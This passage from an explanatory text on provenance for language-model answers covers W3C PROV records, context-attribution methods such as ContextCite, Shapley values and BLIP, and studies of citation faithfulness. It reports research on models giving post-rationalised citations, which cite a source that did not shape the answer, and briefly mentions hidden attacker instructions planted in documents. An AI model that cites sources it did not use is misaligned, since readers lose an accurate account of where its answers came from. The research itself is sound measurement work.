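3. If it always returns "true", its result depends on nothing, and the smallest correct record is empty. Otherwise, some results need at least one colour.
4. A procedure that found the smallest record would therefore reveal whether any two queries are equivalent. Logicians have proved that no procedure can do this for queries in general.

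A language model with a limited context has finitely many possible inputs, so this proof does not apply to it directly. Trying them all is still infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens. Cheney and colleagues note that the problem is intractable even for formulas whose inputs can only be true or false.

In practice, a database can pass the colours along as it computes, so that the sum of two numbers receives the colours of both. This produces a correct record, but often not the smallest one. For example, subtracting a table from itself always leaves an empty table, yet this method marks the empty table as dependent on everything in the original.

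Even the smallest list of inputs would not show what the program did with them. *A Core Calculus for Provenance* (Acar, Ahmed and colleagues, 2013) describes a function that returns 6 and depends on the inputs 1, 2 and 3. The function may have added them, multiplied them, or read all three and then returned a fixed 6. Distinguishing these cases requires expression provenance, the paper's term for the formula by which the program computed the value.

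### Why a strict list would include nearly the whole prompt

Most language models are transformers, which process the context in a series of layers. In each layer, every token has a list of numbers, and a step called attention updates this list by mixing in the lists of earlier tokens. A strict dependency record for such a model would have to track this mixing.

1. Attention gives every earlier token some weight. The network computes a score s for each token, and the token's weight is eˢ divided by the sum of the same expression over all the tokens. This is never exactly zero. A token whose score is 10 below the highest still gets about 0.00005 times the highest weight.
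2. Changing any token in the context will therefore normally change the probabilities of the next token, if only slightly.
3. Each token of the answer joins the context for the tokens after it, so later tokens also depend on whatever influenced the earlier ones.
4. A strict dependency record has to list every part of the input on which the result depends.
5. The record for almost any answer will therefore list nearly the whole prompt.

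The first premise has exceptions, because some models restrict attention to nearby or selected tokens, and rounding can turn a tiny weight into zero. These exceptions shorten the list less than one might expect, since information from a distant token can still travel through the tokens in between, one layer at a time.

A more serious objection is that a slight change in probability usually doesn't change the answer's text. If "the result" means only the text, most commas in d3 are probably irrelevant, and the smallest correct record might omit them, though nobody could compute that record. Whole documents are harder to omit, because the definition covers every possible change to them. If someone replaced d3 with a notice that Northfield has corrected its revenue to $60 million, the assistant would probably give another answer, so in this sense the answer does depend on d3. That is useful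 to know if d3 is a web page that anyone can edit, but it doesn't help a reader who wants to know where the 46 came from.

The first of two ways to shorten the record is slicing, which keeps only the steps that led to a chosen value in the result. *Provenance Traces* includes an example in which a long trace shrinks to an expression with three input fields. The slice for "€46 million" might be "50 × 0.92". But Cheney and colleagues warn that such a simplified expression may no longer hold if the input changes, so the shorter record gives up fidelity. Transformers add a further problem, because a careful slice would lead back to the whole prompt, by the argument above, and someone would have to decide which steps to ignore.

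The second way is to measure how strongly each source influences the answer and drop those below a threshold, but this gives up completeness. Suppose the model gives "€46 million" a probability of 95%. Removing d1 lowers this only to 94.5%, because d2 still contains the figure, and removing d2 instead has the same effect. With a threshold of one percentage point, the record would omit both documents, although removing them together might leave the model with no figure.

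### Writing the example in W3C PROV

*PROV-DM* (2013), the World Wide Web Consortium's standard vocabulary for provenance records, distinguishes three types of things. Entities are things with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a particular version of a web page. Activities happen over a period of time and use or produce entities. Agents, which may be people, organisations or running software, bear some responsibility for what happens. The main relations are "used", "was generated by" and "was derived from".

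In PROV's notation, a basic record of the revenue example could look like this:

```
entity(question)
entity(d1, [ prov:type="annual report" ])
entity(d2, [ prov:type="press release" ])
entity(d3, [ prov:type="article" ])
entity(request)
entity(r, [ ex:rate="0.92" ])
entity(answer, [ ex:text="€46 million" ])

activity(reply)
activity(lookup)
agent(assistant, [ prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent' ])
wasAssociatedWith(reply, assistant)

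used(reply, question)
used(reply, d1)
used(reply, d2)
used(reply, d3)
wasGeneratedBy(request, reply)
wasStartedBy(lookup, request, -, -)
wasGeneratedBy(r, lookup)
used(reply, r)
wasGeneratedBy(answer, reply)

wasDerivedFrom(answer, d1)
wasDerivedFrom(answer, r)
```

The activity "reply" covers the model's work on the question, and "lookup" is the run of the currency tool. The "wasStartedBy" line identifies the model's request as the trigger of the lookup rather than a source of the exchange rate. PROV also distinguishes between kinds of derivation, such as quotation, in which the new entity repeats some or all of the old one.

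The operator's software could log everything above the last two lines, if "used" means only that a text was in the model's context. The last two lines claim that the answer was derived from d1 and r, and PROV has no rule for checking that. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint while making the picture, but we would not normally say that the picture derives from it. A derivation also requires that the paint had some influence on the picture, and the standard leaves it to others to determine whether it did. In the revenue example, d3 probably had no influence on the answer. The press release may have had none either, but the log would be the same whether it did or not.

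Software can check a PROV record for contradictions. A W3C companion specification defines a valid record as one that describes a consistent history. A record would fail if it showed the model using the exchange rate before the tool generated it, because an entity does not exist until it is generated. Another W3C companion document shows that valid records correspond to satisfiable logical theories, which means that they could be true. If the operator replaced the second-last line with "wasDerivedFrom(answer, d3)", the record would still be valid but very likely false. This notion of consistency is therefore weaker than the one in *Provenance Traces*, which compares the record with the values in the actual run.

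PROV also has no counterpart to fidelity. Its relations have past-tense names because they describe what happened, not what may happen. The record above would not help a reader predict the answer for a different annual report.

### The seven conditions

None of these frameworks was made for language models, and each covers only some of what a reader would need. The list below draws seven conditions from them for judging a record of a model's answer. It is not a published standard. Each condition has a test question, and a record meets the condition if the answer to that question is yes.

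1. Binding. Does the record identify exactly one answer, one model version with its settings, and one version of every source? This condition comes from the fixed aspects of PROV entities. W3C treats the BBC's home page on 3 April 2012 as a different entity from the page on the following day. Acar and colleagues describe what can happen without such information. In 2008 an undated story about United Airlines' near-bankruptcy in 2002 appeared on the main page of Google News, and the airline's share price fell sharply within hours.

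2. Consistency. Did everything in the record happen in this run? The condition comes from *Provenance Traces*. A record with the step "multiplied 50 by 0.92" fails if the model recalled the euro figure from memory, even though the multiplication is correct.

3. Completeness. If someone changes anything that the record omits, do the answer and its probability stay the same? This is dependency-correctness, with the probability as part of the result.

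4. Fidelity. If someone changes an input and runs the model again, does the answer change as the record predicts? This also comes from *Provenance Traces*. Since sampling involves chance, the prediction should be about probabilities, unless the seed is fixed.

5. Sufficiency and minimality. Does the model give the same answer from the listed sources alone, and does it stop doing so when any one of them is missing? The origin is the database researchers' idea of a minimal witness.

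6. Typed relations. Does the record correctly state how each source relates to the answer? PROV contributes quotations and triggers, and expression provenance contributes "computed from". "Supports" has to come from elsewhere, because PROV's relations describe how something came about and not whether it is justified.

7. Integrity. If anyone alters the record afterwards, including the company that runs the model, will a reader be able to tell? This condition responds to a gap that Acar and colleagues point out. Almost all earlier research on provenance assumed that nobody would try to forge the records. Integrity doesn't make a record true, since an operator can write down something false at the start and then preserve it perfectly.

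Anyone applying the tests has to decide which answers count as the same, which changes to try, and whether a "source" is a document, a sentence or a token. The replay record passes the first four tests for changes within the context, if it also identifies the source versions. It fails the fifth because it contains d3, and the sixth because it contains no relations. Whether it passes the seventh depends on how the operator stores it.

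Completeness and minimality can conflict. If the press release, d2, made "€46 million" slightly more likely, a complete record has to include it. But a single list of sources that includes d2 is not minimal, since d1 and r are enough. A record can satisfy both conditions by listing both minimal sets, {d1, r} and {d2, r}. If d3 also shifted the probability a little, it belongs in a separate entry for texts that had an effect but did not supply the figure.

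## Testing which parts of the prompt the answer depends on

Anyone who can rerun a model can check some of these conditions without looking inside it. They treat the model as a database query whose text is unknown. They remove part of the context, such as a document, a sentence or a single word, and see what happens to the answer. Researchers call this context attribution.

Instead of generating a new answer each time, the tester can place the original answer after the altered context and run the model once to get the probability of each token in that answer. Let N be the set of all n parts of the context, and let v(S) be the value of the original answer when the model receives only the parts in S. Researchers often take v(S) to be the logarithm of the answer's probability. For the revenue example, it is simpler to let v(S) be 1 if the assistant still answers "€46 million" and 0 otherwise.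 Assume that the polynomial (d1 + d2) · r describes the assistant correctly and that neither figure is in model memory.

### Giving each part a score

The simplest method, leave-one-out, scores part i by the loss from removing it alone:

v(N) − v(N without i)

This takes one run per part, plus one for the full context. The exchange rate scores 1, while d1, d2 and d3 all score 0, as in the test for counterfactual causes. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the extreme case, a team of AI agents where each member has an identical clone. Removing any one agent changes little, because its clone can do the same work.

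Much recent work has tried to reduce the computation that leave-one-out requires. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) uses a smaller model in place of the one under test, but the smaller the substitute, the less its scores match those of the original. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proves that far fewer runs can be enough if the model is "stable", which roughly means that the joint effects of removing many tokens fade quickly as the number of tokens grows. Up to a constant factor, √log(1/ε)/ε runs then estimate all the scores to within an error proportional to ε, however long the prompt is. The method needs the model's gradients, which outside users of a commercial assistant cannot obtain, and the experiments used a small open model, Llama-3.2-1B. Computing leave-one-out scores faster also doesn't change what they measure, so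 both copies of the revenue figure would still score zero.

ContextCite, a method by Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, removes many parts at once:

1. Toss a coin for each sentence to decide whether to keep it. Repeat this to get, say, 32 altered contexts.
2. For each altered context, compute the probability p of the original answer and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)). A linear formula suits this quantity better because, unlike p, it has no upper or lower limit.
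3. Fit the formula b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ to these values, where xᵢ is 1 if sentence i was kept and 0 if not. The fit minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to |w₁| + … + |wₙ|, which sets most weights to exactly zero.
4. Use wᵢ as the score of sentence i.

A small number of runs is enough because the answer usually depends on only a few sentences. If k of the n sentences affect the answer, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to k log n. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough to identify the two mainly responsible for the answer. In tests with two small models on three collections of questions and news articles, 32 runs identified influential sentences at least as well as the alternatives, including the model's own attention weights.

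The revenue example shows what happens with duplicates. Without the penalty, and with v as the quantity to predict, a part's weight is the average of v over contexts that contain it minus the average over contexts that do not. When d1 is in the context, the answer appears if r is too, which is half the time. Without d1, the answer needs both d2 and r, which happens a quarter of the time. So d1 scores 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4, as does d2, and r scores 3/4. Both documents get positive weights, but the fitted formula predicts poorly. It correctly gives 1 for the full context, but it gives 1/2 for the context without either document, although the answer would then disappear. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that their linear formula might fail when many sources repeat the same information, and they advise users to check it on a few altered contexts not used in the fit.

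The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a third way to share out credit. The parts enter the context one by one in random order, and each part's score is the average amount by which v rises when it enters. In a formula, the score of part i is the sum, over all sets S that do not contain i, of

|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of parts in S. As Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, explain, this is the only rule that meets four requirements. The scores add up to the total value, interchangeable parts score the same, a part that never adds anything scores zero, and the scores for the sum of two values are the sums of the separate scores.

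In the revenue example, d1 makes the difference only if r has already arrived and d2 has not. This happens in only one of the six possible orders of d1, d2 and r (r, d1, d2), so d1 scores 1/6.

| Part | Leave-one-out | Random removal, linear fit | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1, annual report | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| d2, press release | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| d3, unrelated article | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r, exchange rate | 1 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
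| Runs for n parts | n + 1 | 32 in the tests above | 2ⁿ |

The Shapley value distinguishes the annual report from the unrelated article, but the report's score still depends on how many documents repeat the figure. If ten documents stated the revenue, each would score 1/110 and the rate would score 10/11. The exact calculation is also impractical for long contexts. It takes 1,024 runs for ten documents and would take about 3 × 10²⁹ for 98 sentences, so researchers sample subsets instead. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) uses ten sampled subsets per document when there are too many documents to calculate the value exactly.

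Patel and colleagues reduce the processing further by not rerunning the assistant at all. A second model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each one, and a short calculation turns the ratings into Shapley values. This used less than 6% of the text processing of the full method, but it credits sources for supporting the answer, not for influencing it, so a document that the assistant ignored would receive the same credit as an identical one that it used.

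*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) introduces a score designed for repetitive contexts. It measures how much information a part of the context gives about the next token beyond what the rest of the context gives. In the paper's example, a person asks the way to a café. One passer-by says to turn left, a second repeats the advice, and a third says something else. An explanation of the left turn should credit the first passer-by and give the second almost no credit. But the paper also proves that two exact duplicates both score zero, because each adds nothing once the other is known. A single number per source cannot show that either of two documents would be enough on its own, which the polynomial shows with a plus sign.

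### Scores when the model already knows the answer

These tests leave the model's memory in place, so a low score can mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model has the same information in its weights. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested whether four methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, could tell these cases apart. They trained three open models further on cybersecurity texts, then asked 1,987 questions and supplied six passages with each, three from the training texts and three from texts left out of that training.

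After the training, the methods ranked the passages differently. Agreement between the two sets of rankings was between 0.34 and 0.56, where 1 means identical. Trinh and colleagues then converted the scores into guesses about which passages the model had been trained on. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for chance.

They treat the changed rankings as a fault because a passage that supports an answer still supports it after the training. But a measure of influence should change somewhat. In the revenue example, the annual report's responsibility fell from 1/2 to 1/3 when the model also remembered the dollar figure. The labels also don't show what the model used, since it could have read a passage in the context even if it had also seen that passage in training. The main limitation for provenance is that the scores don't show why a passage scored low.

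### Finding sentences that reproduce the answer

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) looks for a set of sentences that is enough to produce the answer, instead of scoring every sentence. Part of the motivation comes from journalists who use language models to find officers' names in police use-of-force records. The records cover more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages, and the journalists often have to read whole documents to check an answer.

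One shortcut is to ask the model which sentences it used. Lin and colleagues did this with 500 questions from each of five collections, then asked each question again with only the chosen sentences as context. GPT-4o mini reproduced its answer in 65% of cases, GPT-4o in 74% and Gemini 2 Flash in 53%. Developers have since replaced all three models, and current ones may do better. Choosing the 10% of the text most similar to the question and answer worked in 49% to 78% of cases, depending on the collection.

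Their system, BLIP, tests the sentences before it returns them. Let T be the text, Q the question and A the model's answer from the whole text. The paper defines three kinds of set:

- A set of sentences P from T, in their original order, is verifiable provenance if the same model gives an answer equivalent to A when it receives only P and Q.
- P is minimal if removing any one sentence from it changes the answer.
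- P is strictly minimal if no smaller part of it, of any size, reproduces the answer.

Verifiable provenance applies the database researchers' idea of a witness to a program that nobody can read. Their minimal witness corresponds to the strictly minimal set, whereas a minimal set in BLIP's sense may contain a much smaller one that also produces the same answer. "Verifiable" means that someone can repeat the test, and does not imply protection against forgery. If two answers differ in wording, another language model judges whether they mean the same thing. Such models judged correctly on about 94% of 2,000 test pairs.

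Trying every subset would take 2ⁿ runs, so BLIP works in two phases. The pruning phase divides the text into 20 blocks and ranks them by their relevance to the question and answer. It adds blocks in order of rank until the model reproduces the answer. If about eight blocks are not enough, it switches to a binary search for the smallest number of top-ranked blocks that is.

The refinement phase goes through the remaining sentences from last to first and deletes each one the answer doesn't depend on. It repeats this until a pass deletes nothing. A faster version tries deleting one sentence, then two, then four, and returns to one when the answer changes. Because deletion starts at the end, successive prompts share the same opening, so the software can reuse earlier computation, which providers charge less for.

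Suppose BLIP refines the revenue example with the parts in the order d1, d2, d3, r. It keeps r, deletes d3, deletes d2 because d1 still contains the figure, and then has to keep d1. The result is {d1, r}. If the press release had come first, the result would have been {d2, r}, so which of the two documents the record includes depends only on their order.

### Whether more text preserves the answer

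Lin and colleagues adapt the idea of a monotone query to language models in two versions. A task is strongly monotone if any set of sentences that reproduces the answer still does so after any other sentences from the text are added. It is weakly monotone if every set that reproduces the answer can be expanded to the full text by adding one sentence at a time, in some order, with the answer reproduced at each step.

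Refinement always ends with a minimal set, because its last pass tests the removal of each remaining sentence. The paper also proves that every minimal set is strictly minimal if the task is weakly monotone. Suppose a minimal set P contained a smaller set P′ that reproduces the answer. Weak monotonicity would then give a chain of sets from P′ to P, each larger than the last by one sentence, that all reproduce the answer. The set just before P would be P without one sentence, which contradicts the minimality of P.

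This proof has a gap. The printed definition guarantees a chain from P′ to the full text, but that chain need not include P. Suppose a text has four sentences, and the only sets that reproduce the answer are {1}, {1, 4}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 2, 3} and the full text. Each has a chain to the full text, so the task is weakly monotone. The set {1, 2, 3} is minimal because none of {2, 3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2} reproduces the answer, yet it contains {1}, which does. The theorem holds for strongly monotone tasks, or if the definition requires a chain between any two sets that reproduce the answer when one contains the other.

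To measure strong monotonicity, Lin and colleagues started from a minimal set and tested 100 random larger sets for each question. On average, 88% to 94% of these reproduced the answer, depending on the model. These figures measure how often added text preserves an answer, although the paper presents them as shares of strongly monotone tasks. A task with even one failure is not strongly monotone. For weak monotonicity, they searched for a chain from the minimal set to the full text and found one in about 97% to 99% of cases. These results suggest that language models usually behave like monotone queries on such questions. They do not show that BLIP's sets are strictly minimal, because the researchers searched only for the kind of chain in the printed definition.

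### Results and costs

In its recommended form, BLIP returned sets that averaged from 2.8% of the text for legal contracts to 11.3% for short medical abstracts. Finding these sets cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the original question. On a collection of scientific papers, deleting one sentence at a time from the full text cost more than 100 times as much and took over two hours per question. ContextCite needs 32 runs, but it scores every sentence.

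The sets reproduced the answer in every case because BLIP keeps only sets that have passed that test. Comparing them with the evidence a person would need is more informative. Lin and colleagues call a set true provenance if it enables a person to reach the same answer as the model. For two collections of questions about tables, they had lists of the correct rows. BLIP's sets always included those rows and matched them exactly for 96% to 100% of questions. When asked directly, the three models chose exactly the correct rows for 58% to 83% of questions.

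In a study using four documents, eight participants rated the usefulness of BLIP's sets at 4.75 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.1 for passages found by similarity search. They judged that BLIP's sets contained the right amount of information in 82% of cases, compared with 21% for the search passages. These gaps are large, but the study is too small to give the exact figures much weight.

BLIP can also look for several minimal sets by repeatedly splitting the text in half and searching the halves that reproduce the answer. Users might want several because a single set can reproduce the answer without supporting it. In one example in the paper, the question is when a scientific paper was published, and one of the sets found contains only a reference-list entry for a different paper from the same year.

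Finding up to five sets raised the cost from about 1.3 times that of the original question to about 1.8 times. The search can still miss some sets. In the revenue example, the first half of the context, d1 and d2, lacks the exchange rate, and the second half, d3 and r, lacks the revenue. Neither half reproduces the answer, so the search stops after returning one set from the whole context. The user would not learn that {d1, r} and {d2, r} are each enough.

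### Sets that reproduce an answer for the wrong reason

Lin and colleagues warn that their method is less useful for averages and negation. For example, the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, and the set {3} has the same average, but nobody would accept {3} as the source of the result. If the refinement phase were applied to the whole list, it would keep 5 and 4, delete 3 because the average of 1, 2, 4 and 5 is also 3, and then keep 2 and 1. The record could therefore contain only 3 or every number except 3, depending on how the pruning phase ranks the numbers.

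Yes-or-no questions, which made up 71% of the questions about legal contracts, cause a related problem. If a contract has no non-compete clause, a model asked whether it has one should answer "no", and a person would have to read the whole contract to confirm that. But the model may also answer "no" when given only a single unrelated sentence, and BLIP could then return that sentence as minimal provenance.

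A model may need none of the supplied sentences if it learned the answer in training. When a user supplies an encyclopedia article on Portugal and asks for the capital, the model will answer "Lisbon" with or without the article. Under BLIP's definitions, the empty set then reproduces the answer, and refinement can delete every sentence. Lin and colleagues do not discuss this case, though two of their five collections contain questions about Wikipedia articles, whose contents models have often learned in training. To address this case, a record could include the result of one extra run with no documents. A reader who saw an empty set would then know that the model did not need the article, but not whether the model used it.

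A set that is enough by itself may also differ from what the model used when it had the full context. Suppose the assistant tends to take the revenue from the last document that states it. In the original run, it took the $50 million from the press release, d2. When BLIP deletes d2 during refinement, the assistant takes the figure from d1 instead, and the record names {d1, r}. BLIP's observation is accurate, but it comes from a run without d2, so the record omits the document the assistant originally used.

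Changing a figure can reveal more than deleting it. If the tester changes the revenue in d2 to $60 million and leaves d1 unchanged, this assistant will answer "€55.2 million". The same change in d1 would have no effect. Together, these results are good but not conclusive evidence that d2 supplied the figure, because a model may treat documents that contradict each other differently from documents that agree.

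The paper's distinction between verifiable and true provenance does not cover this difference. Verifiable provenance is about what would be enough for the model to reach the answer, and true provenance is about what would be enough for a person to reach it. The paper also treats true provenance as undefined when the model's answer is wrong, since no evidence should lead a person to it. Wrong answers matter most to someone looking for the cause of a mistake, and removal tests can still help with them. If a model misreads a sentence, ContextCite should give that sentence a high score, even if it doesn't support the answer.

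Deletion can also change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie. Testing only part of an answer creates another difficulty. If the assistant writes "$50 million, or about €46 million" and the tester asks where the 46 came from, the usual method leaves the earlier words of the answer in place. The model can then calculate the 46 from the 50 in its own answer, so removing both documents may have little effect.

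### How removal tests meet the seven conditions

BLIP's minimal sets satisfy the fifth condition, sufficiency and minimality, almost by definition, because the system runs the same test. They do less well on fidelity. Deleting d1 from the full context would leave the answer intact because of d2, but a reader who sees {d1, r} might expect the answer to disappear.

Scores can predict the effect of deletions more directly. Trinh and colleagues had ContextCite rank random deletions by their predicted effect, and its rankings had a correlation of 0.77 to 0.97 with the actual ones across three models and three collections. They caution that this measure favours ContextCite, which fits its scores to the same kind of deletion. A reader also could not use the scores to predict the effect of an edit, such as Northfield correcting its revenue to $60 million.

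None of these methods meets the consistency condition, because they observe altered runs rather than the steps of the original run. They also fail the completeness condition whenever they give duplicates a score of zero or delete them, and removing text from the context doesn't test what the model contributed from memory.

The scores also don't record the type of relation between a source and the answer. In one test, ContextCite traced a model's refusal to summarise an article about a town in New York to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The sentence triggered the refusal and supported no claim, but its score looked like that of any other source. Scoring sources without regard to type can still help in security work. When attackers hid instructions in a document and changed the answer, ContextCite ranked the hidden text first in more than 95% of cases.

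Binding and integrity depend on who runs the tests. A fair test needs the exact context and model version that produced the answer, but users of commercial assistants often cannot see the operator's instructions or keep using an old version of the model. In those cases, only the operator can repeat the run with one part of the prompt removed, and the reader has to trust the operator's report of the result.

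## Citations to retrieved sources

Most users cannot rerun an assistant with parts of the prompt removed, but many assistants provide citations, such as "€46 million [d1]". The marker shows where to check the figure, and many readers will also assume the assistant got the figure there. How much a citation can guarantee depends partly on how it was made.

### Three ways to attach a citation

The model can write the citation while it answers. The operator numbers the retrieved documents and instructs the model to end each sentence with the number of its source. The model then produces "[1]" by sampling, like any other text, so it can pick the wrong number. Software can at least reject a number that matches no document. Without a list of documents, even the source may be invented. Early versions of ChatGPT commonly produced broken links and made-up titles, according to Wallat, Heuss and colleagues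 (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means adding retrieved documents to the context.)

Software can also add citations after the answer is complete, by searching a collection for passages that match each sentence. The sources are real, and a further check can remove passages that don't support the sentence. But the search starts from the finished text, so it returns the same passages however the model arrived at its answer. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design. The sources may not have been in the model's context, as with Northfield's filing in the company register.

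The third way is an interface that returns pointers to passages. The AI company Anthropic offers one to developers who use its model Claude, and it works in three steps:

1. Software cuts the supplied documents into sentences, which Anthropic describes as the smallest units that a citation can point to. Developers can also supply their own pieces.
2. The model receives the pieces with the question and writes its answer, with citations in a fixed format.
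3. Software reads these citations and returns the text and position of each cited passage.

Anthropic's documentation page *Citations* describes the citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The quotations are exact because software extracts them from the document. Willison, a software developer, compares this with an earlier technique called Deterministic Quoting, which developers had to build themselves.

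However, the model still chooses which passages to cite in the second step. A valid pointer can lead to an irrelevant sentence, and a claim may have no citation. Anthropic warns that prompts requiring answers only in JSON, a structured data format, may produce few or no citations.

### What each kind of citation guarantees

A reader might want to know whether a cited source exists, whether it was in the model's context, whether it supports the claim, and whether it influenced the answer.

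| Type of citation | Exists | Was in the context | Supports the claim | Influenced the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number written by the model | If software checks the number | If software checks the number | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Match found afterwards | Yes | No guarantee | Depends on the matching | No guarantee |
| Pointer from an interface | Yes | Yes | No guarantee | No guarantee |

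An operator can answer the first two questions by comparing the citation with its log of the context. Checking whether the source supports the claim requires a person or another model to read it. Liu, Zhang and Liang audited AI search engines in 2023 and found that the cited sources fully supported only about half of the engines' sentences, but those products have changed a lot since.

Recent figures for small open models vary widely with the task and the method of counting. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested four models with 3 to 15 billion weights. When these models took a value such as a date from the context and cited a source, the cited passage contained that value in 85.7% to 99.5% of cases. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B cited exactly the required documents for only 0.1% of 6,808 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark in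 which each question needs facts from more than one document. An answer failed if it cited an extra document or wrote "from Document 1" instead of using the citation marker. Neither experiment tested the search products people use, which have larger models and their own retrieval.

### Correct and faithful citations

Checking whether a source influenced a claim is harder than checking whether it supports the claim. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the source supports the claim, and faithful only if the source was also in the context and had a causal effect on the claim. If a model answers from memory and then cites a document that happens to support the answer, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which they call post-rationalisation.

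Their test relies on the idea that adding irrelevant material should not change a faithful citation if the answer stays the same. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that the company Cohere trained to cite sources, and questions that people had asked about topics covered in Wikipedia. The test had three steps:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
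2. The researchers copy a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for it.
3. The model answers again, and they check whether it now cites the altered passage.

Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it was a random passage, 57% when it was one the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% when it was one the model had cited for something else.

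The test cannot establish the paper's conclusion that the model post-rationalised up to 57% of its citations. It shows that a few matching words can be enough for the model to cite a passage, which is a good reason to distrust its citations, but the model may still have used the passage it originally cited. Command R+ could also cite several sources for one phrase, so it may have cited the altered passage alongside the original source rather than in its place.

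Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control in which they planted nothing. The control matters most for passages the model had already cited for something else. If every citation of such a passage counts, the rate without planting is 100%, because the researchers selected the passage for having been cited. The same objection applies to the 55% figure if it includes citations for other statements.

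For their main measurement, Khan and Bhuyan used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so a planted passage had to displace the original source to be cited. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the article was still in the context.

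The citation moved in this way for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims in three sets of questions about Wikipedia text, and for 2.9% in a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model may instead have been following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the altered passage now contained words from the answer. Either way, the new citation is poor, because four words without a film title don't support the claim.

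They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. The experiment would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points. However, the agents worked from fixed passages and might behave differently when they do their own searching.

To find out what triggers a citation, Van Dort and Heuss asked Llama-3.1-8B for the capital of Uganda, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant document. They then copied some of the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) from one run into the other and measured whether the model would start a citation or end the sentence. Copying the activations for the word "Uganda" in the question could restore or remove the citation, although the question was identical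 in both runs. The model seems to detect that a name in the question also occurs in the document, and this helps trigger a citation. The activations at the answer itself were not among those with the largest effect.

This suggests that the model may use one process to produce the answer and another to determine whether to cite a source. That would fit the Batman example, since the episode summary contained two names from the question. But the evidence comes from one small model and mostly from prompts with one document. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they could not check whether the two processes overlap.

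### Changing the fact in every document

Abbas and colleagues tested more directly whether an answer came from the documents or from memory. They replaced a value, usually a date, everywhere it occurred in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. They counted the answer as coming from the passages if the model gave the new value, and from memory if it gave the old one. For Northfield, this would mean changing $50 million to $60 million in both d1 and d2. An answer of "€55.2 million" would then point to the documents, and "€46 million" to memory.

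By this measure, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory, depending on the model. Among five sizes of Qwen2.5, the smallest had the lowest rate and the largest had the highest, but Llama-3.1-8B had a higher rate than any of them. The four larger models in the study attached citations to 89–100% of the claims from memory, about as often as to claims from the context, so readers couldn't tell from a citation whether a claim came from memory or the context.

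An earlier version of the experiment produced rates roughly twice as high because the researchers had mistakenly left the passages' titles unchanged. A model could still read "2016" in a title after they had replaced it in the text.

The remaining rates also depend on the size of the change. For Qwen2.5-7B, 4.6% of claims counted as coming from memory when the new date was 2 to 5 years from the old one, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. The original answers had the same origin in all three cases, so the test partly measures how often a model repeats an implausible date. The largest Qwen model objected to the altered source in 140 cases, about a quarter of its answers, and gave both dates, so it had evidently drawn on both the document and its memory.

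Checking whether a passage supported a claim did not help identify answers from memory. Abbas and colleagues used a standard program that estimates whether a passage implies a claim. The probability that it rated a claim from memory as less well supported than a claim from the context was between 0.45 and 0.55, where guessing would give 0.50.

The program failed because it misread the passages. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage containing the claimed value, compared with 96.5% of cited claims from the context, so a simple search for the number would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The paper attributes the failure to a model answering from memory and then picking a source that agrees with that memory. This doesn't explain the result, because the researchers had removed the old value from the documents. It is plausible for ordinary use, because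 if the document and the model's memory agree, the citation is correct in either case.

The best of the ten methods compared measured how much the documents changed the model's probabilities at the disputed value. It scored 0.79 on average, but it mainly detects what the model can answer from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could give the original value without documents for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered documents for 191 of those. At best, only 45% of the claims the method flagged actually came from memory.

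### Influential sources without a citation

The tests above check whether existing citations are unfaithful. The opposite error is to omit a source that influenced the answer. In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) propose measuring correct answers, correct citations and influence separately. They ran their system on 7,405 HotpotQA questions. For each question, a search program supplied ten passages, and Qwen2.5-3B wrote an answer with up to two citations.

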